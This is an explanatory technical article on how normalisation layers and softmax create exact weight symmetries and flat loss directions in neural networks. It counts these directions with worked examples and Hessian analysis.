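# Why normalisation layers create exact symmetries in a network's weights, and how those symmetries lower effective model complexity

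## What are normalisation layers, parameter symmetries and flat directions?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of simple operations. Many of these operations contain adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs on its data. Normalisation layers are operations that rescale the network's intermediate values, called activations, using statistics of those same values. Some versions subtract the mean first. Engineers introduced normalisation layers to make training faster and steadier.

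Normalisation layers also make some of the weights redundant. Each layer discards part of its input, such as the mean or the overall size. Changing the weights in a way that affects only the discarded part leaves the output, and so the loss, unchanged. The network therefore has fewer effective parameters than it has weights.

A normalisation layer is usually next to a linear layer, z = Wx + b. The input x is a list of d numbers, W is a table of weights with m rows and d columns, b is a list of m offsets called biases, and the output z is a list of m numbers. Each row of W holds the weights of one neuron, which multiplies each entry of x by the matching weight and adds up the results.

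### What each operation computes

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed normalising the activations of each example separately, across all the neurons of a layer. For a vector z with m entries, LayerNorm is

LayerNorm(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ is the mean of the m entries, σ² is their average squared distance from μ, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Leave γ, β and ε aside for a moment by setting them to one, zero and zero. The vector (1, 2, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.816, so LayerNorm turns it into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). It turns (11, 12, 13) into exactly the same vector, and (2, 4, 6) too. From the output alone nobody could tell which of the three went in.

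RMSNorm skips the subtraction. It divides z by its root mean square:

RMSNorm(z) = γ ⊙ z / √((z₁² + … + z_m²)/m + ε)

RMSNorm divides an input by its root mean square without first subtracting the mean. The root mean square of (1, 2, 3) is 2.16, so the output is (0.46, 0.93, 1.39). Doubling the input doesn't change the output, as with LayerNorm, but adding 10 to every entry now changes it to (0.91, 1.00, 1.08). Zhang and Sennrich (2019) designed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, on the hypothesis that LayerNorm succeeds because of the rescaling and doesn't need the centring. Their models with RMSNorm matched the quality of those with LayerNorm and ran 7% to 64% faster. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen language model families all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

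*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes the difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm geometrically. LayerNorm projects z onto the set of vectors whose entries sum to zero, then rescales the result to length √m. RMSNorm only rescales. With three entries and no learned scale, RMSNorm outputs can therefore lie anywhere on the sphere of radius √3, while LayerNorm outputs lie on the circle where that sphere meets the plane of vectors whose entries sum to zero.

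BatchNorm is the oldest of the three. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) normalised each neuron separately over the mini-batch, the small group of examples that the network processes together in one training step. Suppose a neuron produces 10, 20 and 60 on the three examples of a batch. The mean is 30 and the standard deviation is 21.6, so BatchNorm replaces the three values with −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. LayerNorm does the same arithmetic, but across the values that different neurons produce on a single example. After training, BatchNorm instead uses a fixed mean and variance for each neuron, estimated from the training data.

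Softmax does not usually go by the name of a normalisation layer, but it normalises too. It exponentiates each entry and divides by the total:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_m))

Softmax outputs a list of positive numbers that sum to one, so networks use it to produce probabilities. For example, it turns the vector (1, 2, 3) into (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). Adding 10 to every entry multiplies the numerator and denominator by e¹⁰, so the output stays the same. Doubling every entry changes the output to (0.016, 0.117, 0.867). RMSNorm has the opposite property, since its output generally changes when a constant is added to every entry but not when every entry is multiplied by the same positive number.

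The parameters γ and β are a learned scale and a learned offset, one of each per neuron. RMSNorm usually keeps γ and drops β. Ioffe and Szegedy added the pair because normalisation alone can restrict what a layer can represent. For example, the S-shaped sigmoid function is nearly straight around zero, and inputs with mean zero and variance one would mostly stay on that straight part. If γ equals the neuron's standard deviation and β its mean, BatchNorm returns the original activations. LayerNorm generally can't recover them this way, because each example has its own mean and standard deviation while γ and β are the same for all examples.

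The constant ε, about 10⁻⁵ in LayerNorm, prevents division by zero. Without it, LayerNorm would be undefined for a vector such as (5, 5, 5), whose variance is zero.

### Doubling the weights

Suppose a linear layer has two inputs and three neurons, with weight rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) and zero biases. On the input (1, 1), it outputs (1, 2, 3). Doubling every weight changes the output to (2, 4, 6). If a LayerNorm comes next, it outputs (−1.22, 0, 1.22) in both cases, so the rest of the network computes the same result.

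Nothing here depends on the input (1, 1). Doubling W and b doubles z for every x, which doubles the mean and the standard deviation, and the factor of two cancels in the division. Doubling the weights before a LayerNorm is therefore a parameter symmetry: a change of the weights that leaves the network's output unchanged on every input it can receive. (The biases have to double along with W. If they are not zero and stay put, z changes its shape as well as its size.)

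Any positive factor c works as well as two. The orbit of a point is the set of all weight settings that a symmetry can reach from it. Under scaling, the orbit of (W, b) is a ray, the half-line from the origin through (W, b). It excludes the origin itself, because a layer with all weights at zero produces no variation for LayerNorm to normalise. It also excludes points on the opposite side of the origin, because a negative factor flips the sign of the output.

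A direction in weight space along which the loss is constant, as it is along this ray, is called a flat direction. Flat here means that the loss stays the same however far the weights move along the orbit, which is a stricter condition than zero curvature at a point. For example, the function w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0, so it would look flat if we measured only curvature there, but it rises as soon as w moves away from 0.

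Orbits can be curved. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number c and its outgoing weights by 1/c doesn't change what the network computes. For a neuron with a single incoming weight u and a single outgoing weight v, the orbit is a curve on which the product uv is constant. The flat direction at each point is tangent to this curve, but the weights have to follow the curve itself to keep the loss exactly constant.

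For small weight changes, *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) uses a simpler test based on the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the weights. The directions in which these derivatives are zero for every input form a subspace, whose dimension can vary with the weights. This is a first-order condition, so a step in such a direction may still change the output by an amount of the order of the step squared. A symmetry guarantees more, because the output stays the same along the whole orbit.

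Strictly, ε makes the invariance to scaling in this example only approximate. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the LayerNorm outputs for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) differ by about six parts in a million, because ε is a slightly larger share of the smaller variance. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* therefore states the scaling symmetry for an idealised BatchNorm without ε. Adding a constant to every entry leaves LayerNorm's output exactly unchanged for any ε, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before it uses ε.

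A loss can also be flat for reasons other than symmetry in this sense. If one corner pixel is black in every training image, the weights on that pixel don't affect the training loss, but they will affect the output on an image where that corner is bright. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes functional symmetries, which preserve the output on all inputs, from data-dependent symmetries, which preserve it only on a particular set of inputs.

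### Symmetries that create no flat direction

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. This permutation symmetry is exact, like the scaling symmetry. A layer of three neurons has six orderings. If the neurons use tanh, an activation function with tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can also change sign together, which gives 2³ = 8 sign choices for each ordering. The layer therefore has 6 × 8 = 48 equivalent weight settings.

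But they are 48 separate points, and two neurons cannot be partly swapped. Halfway along the straight line between a network and its swapped copy, both neurons have the average of the two original sets of incoming weights, and the network generally computes something else. Zhao and colleagues explain that a continuous symmetry, one with an adjustable parameter like the factor c, extends a minimum into a connected set, whereas a discrete symmetry makes further copies of it elsewhere. Only continuous symmetries create flat directions and so reduce the number of directions in which changing the weights can change the loss.

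### Where the idea came from

Ioffe and Szegedy encountered a flat direction while designing BatchNorm. In early experiments they subtracted an activation's mean but computed gradients as if the mean did not depend on the bias b. Each training step changed b, but the subtraction cancelled the change, so the loss stayed the same and b could grow without limit. Their final method accounts for the dependence and omits b, because the mean subtraction would cancel it. They also observed that multiplying the weights W by a constant does not change BatchNorm's output. Later in 2015, *Understanding symmetries in deep networks* analysed the continuous symmetries that BatchNorm creates in a small network.

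Ba and colleagues then tabulated which changes leave each method's output the same. Their table included weight normalisation, which divides each neuron's output by the length of its weight vector. Zhang and Sennrich added a row for RMSNorm. The entries for changes to the weights are as follows.

| Method | Scale the whole matrix W | Add the same vector to every row of W | Scale a single row of W |
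|---|---|---|---|
| BatchNorm | no effect | changes output | no effect |
| Weight normalisation | no effect | changes output | no effect |
| LayerNorm | no effect | no effect | changes output |
| RMSNorm | no effect | changes output | changes output |

In the middle column, adding a vector v to every row of W adds the same number, v · x, to every entry of z. LayerNorm subtracts this shift because it is constant within each example. BatchNorm does not remove it, because BatchNorm normalises each neuron across examples and the shift varies between them. In the last column, BatchNorm can cancel a factor on one row because it gives each neuron its own standard deviation, while LayerNorm cannot because it uses a single standard deviation for all rows. The BatchNorm entries hold when the mean and variance come from the current batch. Once these are frozen after training, scaling W changes the output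 unless they are re-estimated.

Ba and colleagues used the table mainly to explain why normalised networks train well. Parameter symmetry has since become a subject of its own, which Zhao and colleagues have surveyed. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) showed how continuous symmetries extend minima into flat sets. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) connected the weight directions that normalisation prevents from affecting the output to the learning coefficient, a Bayesian measure of a model's effective complexity.

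### Normalisation in a transformer

Today's language models use the transformer architecture, which has many linear layers and normalisation layers, and the order of these layers determines which symmetries it has. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer's backbone as a residual stream. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the stream is a vector that starts as the token's embedding, and every later layer adds its result to it. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately.

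In the pre-norm layout, each of these layers normalises a copy of the stream, computes something from the copy and adds the result to the stream itself:

x ← x + Attention(Norm(x)), then x ← x + MLP(Norm(x))

A final norm comes just before the unembedding matrix, which produces the scores for the next token. The query, key and value matrices of attention (W_Q, W_K and W_V), the first matrix of each MLP and the unembedding matrix all read from the stream through a norm. The embedding matrix, the output matrix of attention (W_O) and the second matrix of each MLP write to the stream.

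The original transformer of 2017 was post-norm, meaning that it applied the norm after the addition, to the residual stream itself. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) traced that design's unstable training to large gradients near the output and showed that pre-norm models could train without the usual learning-rate warm-up. Pre-norm has since become the standard, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025), though some newer models normalise both the input and the output of each layer, a layout known as peri-norm. The labels are not quite settled, as Kan and colleagues class Olmo 2 as peri-norm, while *LayerRoPE* (2026) classes it as post-norm.

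The doubling example does not carry over to a single matrix in a pre-norm transformer. If W_O alone doubles, its contribution to the stream doubles while the others stay the same, so the sum points in a new direction. The example also fails for a matrix that reads from the stream, because that matrix comes after the norm and nothing immediately rescales its output. Shifts do carry over. LayerNorm gives the same result if one adds a constant to every entry of its input, and in a pre-norm transformer with LayerNorm, every layer that reads the stream does so through such a norm, so the stream's mean has no effect on the network's output. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to remove the mean. It centres the embeddings, the matrices that write to the stream and their biases so that the mean is always zero, then replaces each LayerNorm with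 RMSNorm, which needs less computation. The converted model is arithmetically equivalent to the original and takes 1% to 10% less time to train and run.

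## How does an operation that discards a direction hide changes in the weights?

In a linear layer z = Wx, a change to the m × d matrix W can leave the rest of the network unaffected in two ways. If no input uses the part of W that changed, z stays the same, and the symmetry is called input-side. If z changes, but only in a way that the next operation discards, the symmetry is called output-side. Both are easiest to follow without a bias, so we assume for now that the bias b is zero and stays zero.

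### A direction missing from the inputs

Suppose that every input x satisfies nᵀx = 0 for some fixed vector n. The product nᵀx stands for n₁x₁ + … + n_d x_d, so the condition means that every input is perpendicular to n. Choose any vector c with m entries, and let cnᵀ be the m × d matrix with cᵢnⱼ in row i and column j. Then

(W + cnᵀ)x = Wx + c(nᵀx) = Wx

Adding cnᵀ to W doesn't change the output of W, however large c is. The m entries of c can vary independently, so one missing input direction creates m flat directions in W.

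A LayerNorm just before W removes one direction from W's input. Its output, before the learned scale and offset, always sums to zero, so n can be the all-ones vector **1** = (1, …, 1). For example, a neuron with weights (4, 0, 1) and input (−1.22, 0, 1.22) outputs 4 × (−1.22) + 1 × 1.22 = −3.66. Adding 5 to all three weights gives (9, 5, 6), and the output is still 9 × (−1.22) + 6 × 1.22 = −3.66. Each neuron can have its own shift, which accounts for the m directions.

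*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* gives a general count based on d_s, the dimension of the inputs' linear span, which is the smallest subspace through the origin that contains them. The matrices U with Ux = 0 for every input x form a space of dimension m(d − d_s). LayerNorm makes d_s equal to d − 1, so this dimension is m. The outputs of RMSNorm can lie anywhere on a sphere, and no nonzero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so d_s stays at d and the dimension is zero. Later layers cannot undo this symmetry, because they receive exactly the same z as before.

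If the layer has a bias b, a change in W can also be hidden when nᵀx equals the same nonzero number k for every input x. Adding cnᵀ to W then adds kc to the output, and subtracting kc from b cancels it.

LayerNorm makes the sum zero for every input to the network, so this symmetry is functional. A symmetry is data-dependent if n is missing only from the training data.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, counted both kinds. They trained a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, then copied the weights into a network without the ReLUs. In this linear copy, changing the weights along 383,232 directions had no effect on the output for any input. Another 26,748 weight directions affected the output only through 2,972 input directions along which the images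 barely varied.

The second number, 26,748, counts nine new flat directions for each of the 2,972 missing input directions. The first layer has 128 neurons, so each missing input direction makes 128 weight directions flat, or 380,416 in total. But the linear copy's ten output scores can differ in only nine ways that matter, because softmax cancels a shift common to all ten. The other 119 weight directions have no effect on the output for any input, so the larger count already includes them. Flat directions from different sources can overlap, so one cannot simply add the counts.

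### Changes that the next operation discards

Now let the inputs be unrestricted, and let N be the operation that receives z. A small weight change ΔW moves z by ΔWx. The effect on N's output depends on its Jacobian J(z), the table of derivatives whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with zⱼ. To first order, the output changes by J(Wx)ΔWx. The weight change therefore has no first-order effect if

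J(Wx) ΔW x = 0 for every x

The weights are the same for every input, so a single ΔW must satisfy this equation for all inputs.

*KiteNorm* (2026), which proposes a new way of placing LayerNorm in deep transformers, derives LayerNorm's Jacobian step by step, leaving out ε:

1. Raising one entry of z by a small amount t raises the mean μ by t/m. Subtracting the mean therefore has the Jacobian I − **11**ᵀ/m, where I is the identity matrix and **11**ᵀ is a matrix full of ones.
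2. The standard deviation σ changes with z at the rate (z − μ**1**)ᵀ/(mσ).
3. LayerNorm divides the centred vector by σ. Combining the two rates with the product rule gives

J(z) = (1/σ) (I − **11**ᵀ/m − ẑẑᵀ/m)

where ẑ = (z − μ**1**)/σ is the normalised vector.

The matrix in brackets is a projection. It removes the parts of a vector that lie along **1** and ẑ and leaves the rest unchanged. These two directions are perpendicular, so m − 2 directions remain. The learned scale γ multiplies the result afterwards, so it cannot restore what the projection removed.

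At z = (1, 2, 3), LayerNorm discards two directions of change and keeps one, (1, −2, 1). Its output stays the same if z moves along **1** to (1.01, 2.01, 3.01) or stretches around its mean to (0.99, 2, 3.01). Moving z along (1, −2, 1) to (1.01, 1.98, 3.01) changes the output from (−1.22, 0, 1.22) to (−1.21, −0.02, 1.24). LayerNorm's outputs for three entries lie on a circle, so they can only move along it.

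The same calculation for RMSNorm gives J(z) = (1/r)(I − zzᵀ/(mr²)), where r is the root mean square of z. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so J(z) has no **11**ᵀ term and discards only changes along z.

Without ε, LayerNorm would completely remove a change along the centred vector. With ε restored, it lets a little of the change through, shrinking it by a factor of ε/(σ² + ε), according to *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025). For (1, 2, 3) and ε = 10⁻⁵, the factor is 0.000015. If the activations were so small that their variance equalled ε, the factor would be one half.

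### Fixed and moving directions

LayerNorm discards two directions of z for each input, the all-ones vector and the centred z. These directions hide very different numbers of weight changes, even though they look equally important in the Jacobian.

Adding a vector a to every row of W, which turns W into W + **1**aᵀ, shifts each z along the all-ones vector. The size of the shift depends on the input, but its direction is always the one LayerNorm discards. The d entries of a can vary independently, so the all-ones vector gives d flat directions.

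The centred z points in a different direction for each input, so a weight change stays hidden only if it moves each z along its own centred vector. Multiplying all of W by a common factor does this, since it stretches every z by the same proportion.

LayerNorm does not hide a weight change that stretches the matrix's output z by different amounts for different inputs. For example, multiplying the first column of the matrix with rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) by 2 and the second by 3 changes z from (1, 1, 0) to (2, 2, 0) for the input (1, 0), and from (0, 1, 3) to (0, 3, 9) for the input (0, 1). LayerNorm cancels both changes. But for the input (1, 1), z changes from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 5, 9), which is not a stretched or shifted copy, so LayerNorm's output changes from (−1.22, 0, 1.22) to (−1.16, −0.12, 1.28).

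This is true in general, because W is linear. Suppose that a weight change stretches the centred outputs for two inputs x and x′ by different factors, and that these outputs point in different directions. The centred output for x + x′ is the sum of the two, so the unequal stretching turns it, and LayerNorm's output changes. The factors must therefore be equal, which leaves one common rescaling of W. (The argument needs at least two different directions. If every centred output lies on a single line, LayerNorm can only output one vector and its negative, and more weight changes have no first-order effect.)

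Ba and colleagues combined both changes in one formula, δW + **1**aᵀ with δ positive, and added that a norm placed only before the weights does not give this invariance. It gives the input-side invariance instead, which involves the rows of W rather than the columns. For example, adding 5 to every weight in one row has no effect if LayerNorm comes just before W, while adding 5 to every weight in one column has no effect if LayerNorm comes just after.

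A discarded direction gives many flat weight directions only when it is the same for all inputs. This also holds for ReLU, which discards small changes to a neuron's input whenever that input is negative. If the neuron is off for half of the inputs, a change to its incoming weights will generally still affect the other half. If it is off for every input, all d incoming weights can change slightly without any effect. Its outgoing weights can then change by any amount, because the neuron always outputs zero and the next matrix receives no input in that direction.

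The operation that discards the direction can also be part of the loss. In a classifier, the last matrix produces one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that adding a constant to every weight in one column of this matrix does not change the probabilities. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) treats this as a symmetry of the cross-entropy loss rather than of the network, because the scores do change. The symmetry would disappear if the loss were the squared error of the raw scores.

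### Dependent activations and dependent derivatives

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the same two mechanisms while looking for a way to describe trained networks without their redundant parameters. They start from the behavioural loss, which is the average squared difference between the outputs of the original network and those of the same network with altered weights. It is zero at the original weights. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes its curvature there, and an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction in which the loss has no curvature.

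At the original weights, this Hessian depends only on the first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights. For an output f, the chain rule splits each derivative into two factors:

∂f/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂f/∂zᵢ) xⱼ

The derivative of f with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is the product of ∂f/∂zᵢ, which depends on the layers after W, and xⱼ, which comes from the layers before it. If the activations satisfy n₁x₁ + … + n_d x_d = 0 on every training example, the derivatives in each row of W satisfy the same relation, so the Hessian has m zero eigenvalues, one for each row. If instead v₁ ∂f/∂z₁ + … + v_m ∂f/∂z_m = 0 on every example, the derivatives in each column satisfy that relation, which gives d zero eigenvalues. When LayerNorm follows W, v is the all-ones vector.

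LayerNorm makes its outputs exactly linearly dependent by construction (up to rounding error), an exception to Bushnaq and colleagues' expectation that real activations would be only nearly dependent. The learned parameters do not remove this dependence. If no entry of γ is zero, dividing each output by its γ and adding up the results always gives the same constant. This relation counts as a linear dependence even though it includes a constant, because Bushnaq and colleagues treat a bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals one.

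The scale direction fits neither case. When a norm follows W, scaling W has no effect because z₁ ∂f/∂z₁ + … + z_m ∂f/∂z_m = 0. This makes the products of activations and derivatives linearly dependent, but neither the activations nor the derivatives have to be, because the coefficients z₁, …, z_m differ between examples. Bushnaq and colleagues name a third source of redundancy, groups of ReLU neurons that are active on the same examples, and they do not expect their list to be complete.

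### When zero curvature is a real freedom

Bushnaq and colleagues treat dependent activations as stronger evidence of a flat direction than dependent derivatives. When activations are dependent, the change in the weights cancels before it reaches z, so the weights can move any distance. Dependent derivatives give the Hessian zero eigenvalues, but the loss may still rise through higher-order terms.

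A layer with a single weight w can produce the w⁴ loss described earlier. Suppose the layer computes z = wx and the next operation squares z, so the output is w²x². The derivative of z² is 2z, which is zero for every x when w = 0, so the Hessian of the behavioural loss is also zero there. But moving w to 0.1 changes the output from 0 to 0.01x², and the behavioural loss grows as w⁴.

An exact invariance avoids this problem because the derivative is zero along the whole path, not just at its starting point. LayerNorm(z + t**1**) changes with t at the rate J(z + t**1**)**1**. LayerNorm discards the all-ones direction at every z, so this rate is zero for every t and the output never changes. Likewise, without ε, LayerNorm(cz) changes with c at the rate J(cz)z, which is zero for every positive c. In the squaring example, the derivative is zero only at z = 0, so it becomes nonzero as soon as w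 changes.

The training loss can be exactly constant along a direction that is not an eigenvector of its Hessian H with eigenvalue zero. Kunin and colleagues derived what each type of symmetry implies for H. If shifting the weights along a fixed direction u leaves the loss unchanged, then Hu = 0 at every point of training. If rescaling a set of weights θ leaves the loss unchanged, then Hθ = −g, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and H is restricted to those weights. The sign is negative because the slope of the loss in other directions shrinks as θ grows, so that doubling θ halves the gradient. θ therefore becomes an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero only when the gradient reaches zero.

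*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) shows that at such a stationary point, the direction of every continuous symmetry lies in the Hessian's null space, the set of directions that the Hessian sends to zero. Someone who counted zero eigenvalues halfway through training, before the weights reached such a point, could find the shifts of a LayerNorm network but miss its scale directions. The behavioural loss avoids this problem because the original weights are always at its minimum.

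In practice, many eigenvalues are close to zero but not exactly zero. Kühn and Rosenow studied where such eigenvalues come from in a small network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons, 3 outputs and 460 weights. With no nonlinearity, 400 directions were exactly flat. As they gradually introduced ReLU, 20 directions stayed flat, one for each hidden neuron, because a neuron's incoming weights can still grow while its outgoing weights shrink to compensate. The other 380 gained curvature roughly in proportion to the square of the nonlinearity's strength. A small measured eigenvalue can therefore be left over from a symmetry that no longer holds.

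The Hessian can also have more exactly zero eigenvalues than the known symmetries account for. In trained three-layer ReLU networks, Arjevani found large sets of zero-curvature directions that the usual weight symmetries do not explain, even when there were more training examples than parameters. Counting exact symmetries therefore gives a lower limit on the number of zero eigenvalues at a minimum of the loss.

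### Counting the flat directions of a 3 × 2 matrix

The matrix with rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) is small enough to count everything. It has six weights and no bias. If LayerNorm follows it, three independent changes have no effect:

- adding a constant to the first column
- adding a constant to the second column
- multiplying the whole matrix by a positive factor.

The changes can also be combined. Adding 4 to the first column, subtracting 1 from the second and then doubling everything gives the rows (10, −2), (10, 0) and (8, 4). The new matrix looks nothing like the old one, but for the input (1, 1) it produces (8, 10, 12), which LayerNorm turns into the familiar (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The argument about stretching rules out any further flat directions, so three of the six weight directions still matter. If RMSNorm follows the matrix instead, the column shifts change the output and only the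 rescaling is left. Five directions then matter. (Each flat direction lowers the learning coefficient by one half, so it is 1.5 with LayerNorm and 2.5 with RMSNorm, down from 3.)

One can check these numbers by running the network on a few inputs and counting the weight directions that have no first-order effect on any of the outputs. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) warns that too few inputs make a network look more redundant than it is, because each input can reveal only a limited number of the directions that do have an effect. With three neurons, each input reveals at most one such direction under LayerNorm, whose output lies on a circle, and at most two under RMSNorm, whose output lies on a sphere. The counts below assume that no test input is a multiple of another.

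| Inputs tested | Directions without effect, LayerNorm | Directions without effect, RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 3 | 1 |

With three or more inputs, the counts stop falling, and the directions still hidden are the exact symmetries. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines the functional dimension as the largest number of weight directions that any set of inputs can reveal. This is the number left after subtracting the symmetries, which here is 3 with LayerNorm and 5 with RMSNorm.

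Grigsby and colleagues showed that the functional dimension of a ReLU network depends on its weights, and the same can happen here. If the rows are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), all the centred outputs lie on one line, and the functional dimension with LayerNorm falls to 2.

Adding a bias gives the layer nine adjustable numbers, and LayerNorm makes four of them redundant. The fourth flat direction adds the same constant to every bias. The rescaling now has to include the bias b. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) calls exact scale invariance of a single weight matrix a strong idealisation because of biases and residual connections.

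## Which weight changes does each normalising operation hide?

The count for the 3 × 2 matrix generalises to any layer z = Wx + b with d inputs and m neurons. If LayerNorm comes next, it hides d + 2 directions: one shift for each column of W, one shift of all the biases together, and one common rescaling of W and b. RMSNorm hides only the rescaling.

In a layer of realistic size, LayerNorm hides many more directions than RMSNorm. The example network in *Understanding symmetries in deep networks* takes 784-pixel images of handwritten digits as input. Its first layer has 64 neurons and 50,240 parameters, including one bias per neuron. LayerNorm after this layer would hide 786 directions, and RMSNorm would hide one.

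### BatchNorm, in training and afterwards

The example network in fact uses BatchNorm, which gives every neuron its own mean and standard deviation. Each neuron's weights and bias can therefore grow by a factor of their own, and each bias can also change by any amount, because BatchNorm subtracts it again. That makes two hidden directions per neuron, 2m in total, or 128 in the example. If the designer leaves out the biases, as Ioffe and Szegedy did, m directions remain. (*Understanding symmetries in deep networks* allows any real factor, but it has to be positive, as with LayerNorm.)

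Most weights in a BatchNorm network belong to a neuron with a free scale. In *AdamP*, Heo, Chun and colleagues (2020) report that these weights make up 95.5% of the parameters in the image classifier ResNet18 and 91.8% in the image classifier ResNet50. The share of flat directions is far smaller, because each neuron has only one scale, however many weights it has.

BatchNorm hides these changes only in training mode, when it computes the mean and variance from the current batch. If we double the weights and bias of the neuron that produced 10, 20 and 60 on a batch of three examples, it produces 20, 40 and 120, and BatchNorm again outputs −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. After training, BatchNorm uses a stored mean and standard deviation. If these are still 30 and 21.6, the doubled values come out as −0.46, 0.46 and 4.17, so the doubling changes what the network computes.

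At inference, each neuron still has two redundant numbers, but BatchNorm no longer hides a change to W and b alone. With fixed statistics, it only multiplies each neuron's value by one constant and adds another, so γ and β can undo a change in the weights and bias. For example, if a neuron's weights and bias are doubled, halving γ and adjusting β restores the original output.

### GroupNorm, softmax and weight normalisation

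GroupNorm splits the m neurons into G groups and normalises each group separately, as LayerNorm does for the whole layer. Each group has its own d + 2 hidden directions, for a total of G(d + 2). Splitting the 64 neurons of the example into eight groups would hide 6,288 directions, about an eighth of the layer's parameters. The formula holds only when each group has at least three neurons. With two, the normalised values can only be 1 and −1 in some order, so many more weight changes have no effect.

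That count is for dense layers, where each neuron has one value per example. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, where a neuron applies the same weights at every position of the image, and GroupNorm averages over positions as well as neurons. Adding the same vector to the weights of every neuron in a group shifts their values by an amount that varies with position, so subtracting a single mean cannot cancel it. Each group keeps only two hidden directions, adding a shared constant to the biases and scaling the weights and biases by a common factor.

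Softmax cancels a shift applied equally to all logits, but not a rescaling of them. It therefore hides d + 1 directions, one for each of the d columns of W and, as Kunin and colleagues note, one for the biases.

For m neurons, weight normalisation hides m directions, one for the length of each neuron's weight vector. The bias is not redundant, because it is outside the division. The symmetry does not depend on the inputs, because the division involves only the weights.

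### How γ and β change the missing direction

LayerNorm also hides changes in the layer after it. Without a learned scale and offset, its outputs sum to zero, so each neuron of the next layer can add a constant to all its weights. The learned parameters change what each weight has to receive. LayerNorm's output is yᵢ = γᵢẑᵢ + βᵢ, where the normalised values ẑᵢ sum to zero. Dividing each output by its γᵢ and adding up the results gives

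y₁/γ₁ + … + y_d/γ_d = β₁/γ₁ + … + β_d/γ_d = k

The right-hand side contains only learned parameters, so k is the same for every input. The vector n from the input-side argument therefore changes from the all-ones vector to 1/γ, whose entries are 1/γ₁, …, 1/γ_d.

For example, let γ = (1, 2, 4) and β = (1, 0, 0), so k = 1. LayerNorm then turns (1, 2, 3) into (−0.22, 0, 4.90) and (3, 1, 2) into (2.22, −2.45, 0). In both cases, dividing each entry of the output by the matching entry of γ and adding the results gives 1. Adding (4, 2, 1), which is four times 1/γ, to the weights of a neuron in the next layer therefore raises that neuron's output by 4 on every input. Lowering its bias by 4 cancels the change.

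Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, derived the 1/γ direction as part of a general theory of weight directions that stop affecting a model's predictions. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, point out that anyone can compute it from a trained model's γ without running the model, and they found it in all nine LayerNorm models they tested. If one entry of γ is zero, 1/γ is undefined, but the corresponding output always equals its β. The weights that multiply that output can then change freely as long as the biases compensate, so the number of hidden directions stays the same.

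Kan and colleagues describe how γ stretches the sphere of normalised vectors into an ellipsoid and β moves its centre. LayerNorm's outputs fill only a flat slice of that ellipsoid. When γ is one and β is zero, the slice passes through the origin and is perpendicular to the all-ones vector. If the entries of γ differ, the slice tilts so that it is perpendicular to 1/γ, and β can move it away from the origin.

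If the slice misses the origin, this symmetry requires the next layer to have a bias. Adding c times 1/γ to a neuron's weights raises its output by kc, where k = β₁/γ₁ + … + β_d/γ_d, and only a bias can cancel this. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* gives the general rule that when the inputs lie on a flat set, the redundancy requires a bias only if that set misses the origin. Leaving the biases out of a network can therefore remove this symmetry, unless k is zero.

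Shirodkar and Narayanan prove with a single example that RMSNorm has no counterpart to the 1/γ direction. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, dividing by the root mean square spreads them evenly over a sphere, and multiplying by γ scales the sphere along each coordinate axis. The outputs vary in every direction as long as no γᵢ is zero, so no direction that depends only on γ can be missing from the outputs for all inputs.

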